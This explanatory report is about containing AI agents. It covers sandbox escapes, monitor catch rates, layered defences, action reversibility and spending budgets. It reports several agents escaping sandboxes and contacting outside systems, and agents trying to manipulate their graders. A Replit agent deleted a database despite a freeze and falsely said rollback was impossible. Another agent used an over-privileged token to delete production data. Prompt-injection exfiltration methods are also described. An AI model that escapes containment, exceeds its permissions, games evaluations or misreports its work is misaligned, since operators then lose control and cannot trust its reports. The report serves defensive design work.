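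OpenAI had also repaired this boundary once before. After an outage in early July, its security team removed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the affected service. According to OpenAI's timeline, the team finished the rebuild on July 8, and the agents got back onto the internet the same day. As Danaher's question about radio waves would suggest, the repair closed the routes that people knew about. But the security team had not understood how much the agents had already done, even though another team had seen some of the activity in May.

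In response, OpenAI said in July that it was accepting slower research in order to tighten its infrastructure. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports a pause in reinforcement learning for new models. At the end of August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Other incidents are harder to classify from the public accounts:

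- In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that a model had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency, according to *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026).
- In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.
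- On July 20, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model slipped out of its sandbox.
- In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest internal model, Green reports, because an agent had made contact with a chatbot outside its environment.

### The case against relying on isolation

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with two other researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that companies can harden their sandboxes, but within six months their agents will be much more capable, and agents with the same motives will look just as hard for holes.

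In the earlier example, an agent with a 1% chance of finding each of a box's 20 flaws had about an 18% chance of getting out. Suppose that engineers remove half the flaws, but the next agent has a 5% chance of finding each one that remains. Its chance of getting out is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so the box has become less safe even though it has improved. To stay at 18%, the engineers would have had to reduce the number of flaws to about four. Cotra's conclusion is that companies also need to change what the agents want. She was struck by how the agents continued after they had found the test's answers, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

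Green, who tries not to work on AI, describes a dispute between security specialists, who think AI companies need better infrastructure, and alignment researchers, who think no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent. Based on the record so far, he sides with the security specialists. He writes that the companies have done containment so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame.

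He nevertheless doubts that good infrastructure would be enough, because a useful agent needs information. He compares a sandboxed agent to an inmate of a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. The walls still help, since they force everything through the gate, but security depends on inspecting what goes through. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, and people might not recognise a disguised message. So another model, the "warden", has to do the inspecting. It must be trustworthy and not much less intelligent than the agent, so any doubt about whether developers can build a trustworthy model applies to the warden too.

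There is some evidence for this worry. When METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the attack, it noticed that the model often uncritically adopted the agent's perspective. But a warden doesn't always need to be a model. For the refund agent, an ordinary program can check everything that passes through the gate, because a refund is just an order number and an amount. Green's argument applies mainly to agents that exchange free text, code or large files with the outside world, though that includes most of the agents people want.

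Current monitors are useful but miss some of the actions they should catch. Anthropic reports that the model behind Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of actions in which the agent goes further than it should. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result probably overstates how well the system would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from this one.

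Green is more worried that agents tend to do what they're told by whoever manages to put text in front of them, a risk neither side discusses much. He imagines a swarm of obedient agents that never leave their sandboxes but carry out the instructions of somebody who has no right to give them. No boundary fails in that case, because both the harmful instructions and the resulting actions go through permitted channels.

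A tight boundary can still help when the model doesn't recognise an attack. In a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences had little to detect because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files the agent could read and the places it could send data would have prevented the leak.

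### The case that the designs were bad

Many security engineers read the same events as evidence of poor engineering. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment that nobody had designed for it. The agents had separate containers, but they could all reach a service inside the boundary that had its own internet access. Horatau calls this "just bad design". He notes that designers of web browsers have long assumed that attackers will eventually get through a sandbox, so they add further defences to limit the damage.

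In Booth's article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly says that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Green adds that OpenAI seems to have had no security team with clear authority over its research tests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepts part of the criticism, writing in *The Defender's Window* that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities.

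Anthropic's experience with its products offers more direct support. The mature, standard components it uses, such as hypervisors and the filters that check requests to the operating system, have held, while the software it wrote itself has failed. Anthropic attributes this to the years of attacks that the standard components have survived. In August it also reported on a review of internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling. Automated monitors found no case of a model breaking the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

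This is encouraging, but most agents in Anthropic's products do ordinary work and have no reason to attack a hypervisor. The security firm Trail of Bits tested whether a specialised hacking model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, could escape from an ordinary virtual machine. It concluded that such a machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Containers are weaker still. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says that "Containers don't contain" because of flaws in the kernel they share.

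So the engineers give the better explanation of what went wrong at OpenAI. But the availability of a mature off-the-shelf product does not prove that a good design would have held. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that companies should improve containment but also prepare for the possibility that even best practice isn't good enough.

### Building a stronger boundary

The Trail of Bits researchers blamed the amount of software that an attacker could reach, including features as innocuous as a display. A boundary holds only if certain code is correct. Security engineers call this code the trusted computing base, and the simplest improvement is to shrink it. Suppose, for illustration, that it contains an average of one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines. A boundary that relies on two million lines would then have about 20 flaws, and an agent with a 20% chance of finding each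 one would almost certainly escape. A boundary that relies on 10,000 lines would have about a 10% chance of containing a flaw, so the same agent would have about a 2% chance of escaping.

A small boundary is of little use if there is a large service inside it. A forum commenter, deepy, proposed removing internet-connected services from the sandbox, making any remaining services read-only, and putting one isolation layer inside another. The commenter argued that escaping from both layers would be much harder than finding a bug in a proxy. Anthropic has retired shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent any single compromised service from opening a path to the internet.

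The seL4 microkernel is small enough that engineers could prove, with a computer checking the proof, that its code does only what a precise specification allows. This rules out whole classes of flaw, including the memory errors behind many attacks on other kernels. Further proofs show that the specification enforces isolation. If the operator has given two programs no shared memory and no channel between them, neither can change the other's data, or read it through any channel that the specification describes. For some processors, the proof extends to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

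The proof also assumes that the hardware works as documented, that the startup code and a small amount of low-level code are correct, and that devices that can write directly to memory are restrained separately. It applies only to certain processors and configurations, and it doesn't cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. An agent would probably also need an ordinary operating system such as Linux, running in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The agent might take over that system completely, but in a configuration that the proof covers, it still couldn't get through the kernel into another virtual machine.

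Such a kernel would have helped in some of the incidents of 2026 but not others. It directly addresses the weakness that Trail of Bits found in ordinary virtual machines. It would not have helped in Anthropic's tests, because it enforces whatever permissions the operator sets, even if the operator has left a connection open by mistake. It also does not make a service safe if the operator has given every agent permission to use that service.

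Physical disconnection, known as an air gap, removes every network connection, including any that the operator has forgotten. Khlaaf, who used to audit systems for nuclear power plants, says that such plants often use air gaps to cut critical systems off from the internet. Experts who spoke to Alspach thought that tests of the most capable hacking models might need air gaps too. That would be a substantial change, because even the strict design that Anthropic recommends for cybersecurity tests leaves one connection open, to the servers that run the model. Those servers would have to move inside the isolated network.

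People still carry things across air gaps. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no internet connection, probably on removable drives. When an agent is tested behind an air gap, somebody also has to take the results out and read them. Air gaps suit laboratories much better than agents that need a network connection to do their job, such as answering email.

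Strong isolation can also weaken other defences. Some companies that considered Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, because the barrier that contains the agent also blocks the software. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The arithmetic of layers

Since any one barrier may fail, security engineers usually want several. The benefit can be enormous if the barriers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time will both fail

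0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that there is also a 0.5% chance of some event that defeats both layers at once, such as an administrator's mistake in a settings file that they share. If *c* is the probability of the shared cause, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' failure rates when it is absent, the chance that both fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

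That is about 0.51%, some fifty times as high as before. More layers of the same kind barely help, because the total can never fall below the 0.5% from the shared cause:

| Layers | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate with a 0.5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

With two layers, halving the chance of the shared cause would cut the failure rate to 0.26%, a much larger reduction than adding a third layer would achieve.

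The companies' own accounts contain a clear example of a shared cause. To measure what their models could do, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the tests without the safeguards that protect their public products. That single decision removed several layers and left the sandbox as the main barrier. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another".

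A more capable agent can also weaken several layers at once. If a new model raises the failure rate of each of two layers from 1% to 10%, the chance that both fail rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. Building the warden from the same model as the agent is another risk, since whatever misleads one may mislead the other.

Even a 0.01% chance of failure on each run would produce about 14 failures in 141,006 runs. Real failures are less evenly spread, because a flaw may go unnoticed for thousands of runs and then, once one agent has found it, let through every agent that learns of it.

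### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The incidents of 2026 don't show which reading is right, because no company had built a boundary that its critics would accept as well designed. A fair test would start with one that had little trusted code, no shared services and an independent check of the settings. The operator would then give successively more capable models a strong incentive to escape, changing the design only to make repairs. If the engineers are right, escapes should become rare and stay rare as the models improve. Cotra's view implies instead that each new generation should find a way out that the last one missed.

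The trial would need many runs. If *n* independent runs produce no escape, the 95% upper confidence limit on the escape rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below about 1% would therefore take 300 runs without an escape, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000. The result would apply only to the models tested.

Someone would also have to make sure that the operator noticed escapes. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents it now knows about, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before they understood them. Testers could plant staged escapes in the records and count how many the monitors catch. Outside investigators would help too. Anthropic has given METR wide-ranging access to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of its incidents.

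Finally, the agents would have to do realistic work during the trial, with the data and tools it requires. Green doesn't dispute that a boundary can be strong, but he objects to what passes through it. A trial in which nothing needed to pass through wouldn't address that objection.

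## Can the effects that matter be undone?

When a boundary fails, the damage depends on how much people can repair afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% of calls labeled irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 actions. Claude labeled the calls with limited information about the systems around them. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. An operator needs to know which calls are irreversible, preferably before the agent makes them.

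### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi, whose scheme sorts actions by how far people can reverse them, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either just before the action or in a version history.
2. The person responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

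A complete log of the refund agent's payments would meet the first condition. But it wouldn't give the shop any power to take the money back, or make a customer forget an email. An action that meets all three conditions belongs to class R1:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 |
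| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval | 115 |

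The last column counts 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Most only read data. Of the 203 that do more, 115 are in R4 and 31 are in R1.

This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because an agent may call a reading tool hundreds of times for each call to an irreversible one. Waghmare and Sufi also rate a tool by the broadest effect it could have, unless a rule covers a narrower use. So a tool that can run any write command on a database is in R4, even if an agent uses it only to correct a spelling mistake.

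A designer can sometimes move an action to a lower class by changing the environment. If software saves a copy of a private file before each edit and confirms that the copy exists, the edit can count as R1. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class. No arrangement of this kind can lower the class of a disclosure.

The labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Disagreement was greatest for the 31 tools that the draft put in R1, the restorable class. Sufi left one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of the disagreement is about scope, since a reviewer who counts every notification that an action sends will find more disclosures. Sufi is a co-author and worked from an AI's suggestions,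 so the review is not independent and can't show which set of labels is more accurate. But an operator who relied on the 31 draft labels would be trusting undo procedures that one of the scheme's designers doubted.

Toolmakers' descriptions are not a safe substitute. MCP lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only, but ten tools with that mark were in R4 in the draft.

### A test on recorded attacks

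Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They worked out where different rules would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. The benchmark's designers had planted an attack in 949 of the runs.

The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. A simple rule requiring approval before every write would have stopped 18 of the 29. Their session guard would have stopped all 29, with only slightly more requests for approval in harmless runs. The guard tracks whether the agent has read any data during the session. If it has, the guard classifies every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

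All 11 of the extra catches came from simulated Slack tasks and depend on how the guard treats fetching web pages. Fetching a page sends a request to somebody's server, and an agent can hide a stolen password in the address it requests. When the researchers counted fetching as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. The result supports treating web requests as a way for data to leave, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of the five classes as a whole.

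The recordings also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody reran them with the guard in place. A live agent might have found another route after a refusal, and a live user might have approved the attack.

### Repairs that erase later work

Restoring an earlier state can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a case in which an agent edits a file and a colleague then edits a different paragraph of it. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A more cautious rule, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit, kept the colleague's work but left the mistake in place.

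The best method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Similar problems occurred in Git and in a database. In Git, a contributor committed a change after the agent did, and the documented undo command removed the contributor's commit instead of the agent's. In the database, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's change also erased the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so anyone who checked only for a match would have called the recovery perfect.

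These were small tests on invented files, and they don't measure how often such losses happen. But the cost for a business is easy to estimate. Suppose the shop copies its database every midnight and takes 20 new orders an hour. At 10 a.m. the agent corrupts the prices of 50 products, and the staff notice at 4 p.m. If they restore the midnight copy, they lose

20 × 16 = 320 orders

even though the agent damaged none of them. Hourly copies would reduce the loss only to about 120 orders, because the staff would still have to go back to 10 a.m. To do better, they would have to notice sooner or repair the prices separately.

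Users of real agents have had similar trouble. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using an agent system's recovery features on real work. Recovery failed in 45 cases and was only partial in 54, which leaves at most 29 complete recoveries. One user of Aider, a coding agent, lost their own uncommitted work when they undid a bad edit. A Kilo Code user found that the revert command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. People are probably more likely to report an undo that fails than one that works, so the usual success rate may be much higher. Even so, the reports show that a recovery feature can work as designed and still leave the user with a loss.

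### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted the live database his application used. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The environment carried out the deletion even though the project was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

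The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that "the rollback did work", according to his posts in LatestLY. The agent may have been mistaken, but a misaligned agent could say the same thing to discourage a repair, so operators should test the recovery procedure themselves instead of asking the agent whether it works.

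Replit's rollback shares a weakness with restoring a whole file. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, it affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started separating development databases from production ones automatically. The rollback could not reverse the trouble caused to Lemkin, for which NDTV reports Masad also offered him a refund.

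A deletion in April 2026 came closer to being permanent. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential problem during a task in a test environment. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes how the agent found a token with far too much authority in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The backups on that volume were also deleted. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single call and caused a 30-hour outage.

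The hosting company, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data, but then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. A delay protects data only if it covers every way of deleting it, and Railway's 48-hour delay covered deletions made through its dashboard but not through the programming interface that the agent used. On May 1, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the interface.

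On April 13, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command, apparently without an AI agent, and asked whether the company had any copy of the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). In this case, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway's disaster backups also covered that volume, a copy may still have existed. A designer working out a worst-case bound should count another company's copy only if that company has agreed to restore it.

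DataTalks.Club also depended on a copy it didn't control after losing its database and automated snapshots to a coding agent in February 2026. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally. In all three cases, the agent couldn't reach the copy that saved the data. But Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that backups saved only part of the data after Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it in July.

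### Agents that repair their own damage

A backup is little help once a malicious program has spread to other computers or a message has gone to the wrong chat channel. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents can deal with such problems themselves.

They first asked people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew eight criteria from the answers, including speed, likelihood of success and avoidance of new harm. They then collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough. But participants often disagreed. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

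To test agents, the researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. In each task, an agent has already caused harm, such as exposing personal data, corrupting files or running malicious code, and has either 15 or 50 steps to repair it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks alone and in two other setups, where it drew up ten plans and another model chose the best. In one setup, GPT-4.1 chose using the eight criteria. In the other, the choice was made by a small model that the researchers had trained on the 1,130 comparisons.

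People then compared the resulting repairs, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings like those in chess. The agent with the trained model scored 120 points more than the agent working alone, which means that people would prefer its repair with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−120/400)) ≈ 0.67

or about 67% of the time. GPT-4.1 with the criteria gained 75 points, or about 61%. Both gains were clearest with the 15-step limit.

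These ratings show which repair people preferred, but not how much harm remained. The preference for quick repairs may also be a poor guide to safety. If an agent has installed a malicious update, disconnecting the computer takes seconds but doesn't remove an attacker who has already reached other machines. The tests also cover only harm that somebody has already detected. Few other benchmarks test repair. *Always-On Agents* notes that AppWorld and τ-bench, which test agents on realistic tasks, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

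Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that recovery may need people or separate systems, because the fault that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. In one example, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to a place that didn't exist. When the user asked for them back, the agent was still working from wrong information about where they were. Li and colleagues' method also depends on an agent willing to make the repair.

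### Harm that no backup reaches

In one BackBench task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public Slack channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, and shares the file in the right channel with an explanation. A careful employee would do much the same, but these steps can't undo the disclosure to a colleague who has already read the spreadsheet.

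Restoring a backup doesn't undo a disclosure, because the recipient still has a copy. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. Sometimes the owner can make the recipient's copy worthless. For example, if a company cancels a leaked password before anyone uses it, the leak may do no further harm. But a patient can't change their medical history, and the man whose address Meta's agent gave to a buyer would have to move house to make that address out of date.

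An operator therefore has to prevent disclosure before it happens. The main danger is an agent that can both read private records and send data out, because a leak requires both abilities. Many useful agents need both, so the operator has to restrict where they can send data. Even an approved address may not be safe, as the leak from Cowork showed.

Physical injury is another harm that people can treat but not reverse. Anthropic's sample included a group of tool calls about moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, though some of the sample's riskier examples may have been simulations. If an agent controls real equipment, designers have to prevent dangerous movements with safeguards the agent cannot change, such as a speed limit or a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the door.

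Money is easier to recover, but only while somebody still has it and can be made to return it. Once a fraudster has spent a refund, the shop has only a claim against someone it may never find. Vanlightly compares the danger to what happened at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes in 2012. The firm lost more than $400 million because most of the trades were binding on it. A spending cap or a delay before settlement has to take effect while the operator still controls the money.

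Lost time and trust are the hardest losses to measure. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had to manage without its software for 30 hours. Lemkin also got his data back, but he still asked how anyone could use Replit in production if it ignored orders and deleted databases. An operator can apologise and pay compensation, but its customers may still not return. If losing them would do serious damage, the operator needs to block the agent's access to the systems they depend on, or have a person approve each change to those systems before it takes effect.

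## Can many small permitted actions add up to a large harm?

Small actions can add up to a large loss even if an operator requires approval for every large or irreversible change. A shop might reasonably let its agent refund $40 without approval, but 10,000 such refunds cost $400,000. If each action can cause a loss of at most *c* and the agent can take *n* actions, the total loss is at most *n* × *c*. Without a limit on *n*, there is no bound. The refund agent's bound of $999,980 held only because the shop had 2,000 orders and allowed one refund for each.

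### One budget for fifty agents

Suppose the shop grows and runs 50 refund agents, each with its own budget of $10,000 a day. The most they can lose together is

50 × $10,000 = $500,000 a day

If all 50 share a single budget of $10,000 a day, they can't lose more than that in a day, however many agents the shop adds. Separate budgets are especially weak when an agent can start other agents, because each new one adds another $10,000 to the possible daily loss. Even the shared budget allows a loss of $3.65 million over a year if nobody notices, so the shop would also want a monthly limit.

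The shared budget needs one trusted ledger that records what all the agents have spent. If two data centres keep separate copies, each centre might approve $10,000 before the copies synchronise. The payment system has to check the ledger before every refund, and no agent can be allowed to write to it, since an agent could then edit the balance to give itself more money.

A shared budget can have the same timing fault as the three simultaneous transfers in AWS's example. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested three agents sharing a budget of 60 units (each a thousandth of a cent) for paid calls to a language model. Each call cost 23 units. The program recorded costs only after each call, so all three agents passed the budget check and together spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. In another version, the program checked the balance and reserved the money in a single step that only one agent could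 perform at a time, and none of its 30 trials went over budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they don't show how common the fault is.

Reserving money in advance can leave some of the budget unused. The locked version set aside 31 units for each call in case it cost more than expected, so only one call went ahead, although the budget could have paid for two. Refunds don't have this problem, because the payment system has the exact amount beforehand.

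The shop could instead divide the $10,000 into 50 fixed shares of $200. The agents would then need no common ledger, but none of them could make a $300 refund, even if the other 49 had spent nothing. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, deducts a new agent's allowance from the budget of the parent agent that delegates work to it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10,000 could have given a child −$5,000 and ended up with $15,000. The next version fixed this.

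*Agent libOS* (2026), another framework, counts each action against the allowance of the agent that takes it and of every agent above it in the chain of delegation. This closes a gap in schemes that limit each child agent's allowance but not the number of children. If a parent has $10,000, ten children with allowances of $10,000 each can spend only $10,000 in total.

A shared budget also lets one bad agent stop the others from working by spending it all early in the day. The shop can reduce this risk by capping each agent at, say, $1,000 of the shared $10,000.

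Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, the most expensive of which involved about $2,150. Knight Capital lost far more in 2012, when its trading software stopped counting the shares it had already traded.

### Knight Capital's missing count

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the loss. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that Knight used a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the markets. Part of the router's code originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code.

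In July 2012, a technician installing new software on Knight Capital's order router missed one of its eight servers. On August 1, incoming orders activated old code on that server, which kept sending small orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. The average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, and lost over $460 million.

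US law already required a limit on the total under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm itself past a pre-set limit. The broker must generally have "direct and exclusive control" of them, for much the same reason that no agent should be able to write to the shop's ledger.

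The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the document that introduced the rule, had even described a similar accident. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. The orders are then worth

1,000 × 300 × $20 × 120 = $720 million

The SEC therefore told brokers to count orders when they enter them, without waiting for trades to go through. It also allowed brokers to divide a customer's limit into fixed shares, such as $200,000 of a $1 million limit for each of five markets, as long as the customer could not use the unspent part of one share in another market.

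Knight had limits, but they were not connected to any system that could block an order. The unmatched trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Staff monitored the firm's positions with a program that showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior employees saw the positions growing. While trying to fix the problem, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

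A $2 million limit that blocked orders automatically would have stopped the router within about a second, because the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, reaching $6.65 billion. If Knight had lost the same proportion of a $2 million position, it would have lost about $140,000. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because Knight's own trading moved the prices.

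Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm was following the rule, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule was therefore like an instruction in an agent's prompt. It prohibited the excess orders but did not stop Knight's systems from carrying them out, so those orders remained in the reachable set.

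Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, later guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among firms' failings.

Knight's case is encouraging because a simple automatic limit would have contained a fault that nobody had foreseen. But a misaligned agent, unlike Knight's router, might try to evade the limit by looking for a kind of loss that the ledger doesn't count.

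### Permissions that are dangerous together

A ledger works for money because losses add up. If one agent can lose $10,000 and another can lose $5,000, together they can lose $15,000. Leaks don't add up this way because they require both access to private data and a way to send it out. The damage from each permission alone is zero, but an agent with both can leak all of the shop's 2,000 customer records.

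Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that two sets of permissions can each be safe and still be unsafe together. The method starts with a list of rules for what an agent can do once it has certain abilities. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything an agent can obtain by starting with that set and applying the rules until they add nothing new. With the single rule that reading and sending together make a leak possible:

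cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

Security engineers have known about this effect for decades, as Spera acknowledges, and the proof is deliberately simple. Because of this effect, a designer can't establish that a system is safe by approving its agents one at a time. The designer has to pool all the permissions of agents that can work together and compute the closure of the whole set, which is fast. If the whole set is safe, every smaller set within it is too, so a designer with 30 tools doesn't have to check each of the more than one billion possible combinations.

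Writing the rules is the difficult part. If they don't list fetching a web page as a way to send data, the calculation will miss a leak through a web address. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that required several abilities at once. Such dependencies are evidently common, although the figure doesn't show how many were dangerous.

The order of actions can also matter. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, focuses on tasks where each step may look reasonable but the sequence ends in harm such as unauthorised access or destruction. A gateway that checks each call separately would have trouble detecting such sequences, so some rules depend on what the agent has already done in the session.

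### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple rule for preventing dangerous combinations. It names three properties that an agent might have in a session, and allows an agent to operate without supervision only if it has at most two of them. Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that manages somebody's email. A spam message could contain instructions to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker, but the attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the properties:

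| Property | How to remove it from the email agent |
|---|---|
| Processes untrustworthy inputs | Let it read only messages from trusted senders |
| Has access to private data or sensitive systems | Run it in a test environment without real data |
| Changes things or communicates externally | Let it send only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft |

A task that needs all three properties requires either supervision, such as human approval, or a new session that starts without the earlier material.

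An agent can also switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it could first search the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems. This prevents leaks because the agent can no longer send anything by the time it reads private data. The loss must be permanent, since an agent that regained its connection could send everything it had read. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard similarly restricts outgoing calls after an agent has read any data.

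Meta designed the Rule of Two to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and warns that it does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. A misaligned model, however, can cause harm without a planted instruction. If all the agent's inputs were trustworthy, the rule would allow it to read private data and communicate freely, and a misaligned agent could then leak the data. To bound the worst case, an operator would have to assume that the agent always has the first property, exposure to untrustworthy inputs, and allow it only one of the other two.

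### Environments that share files and memory

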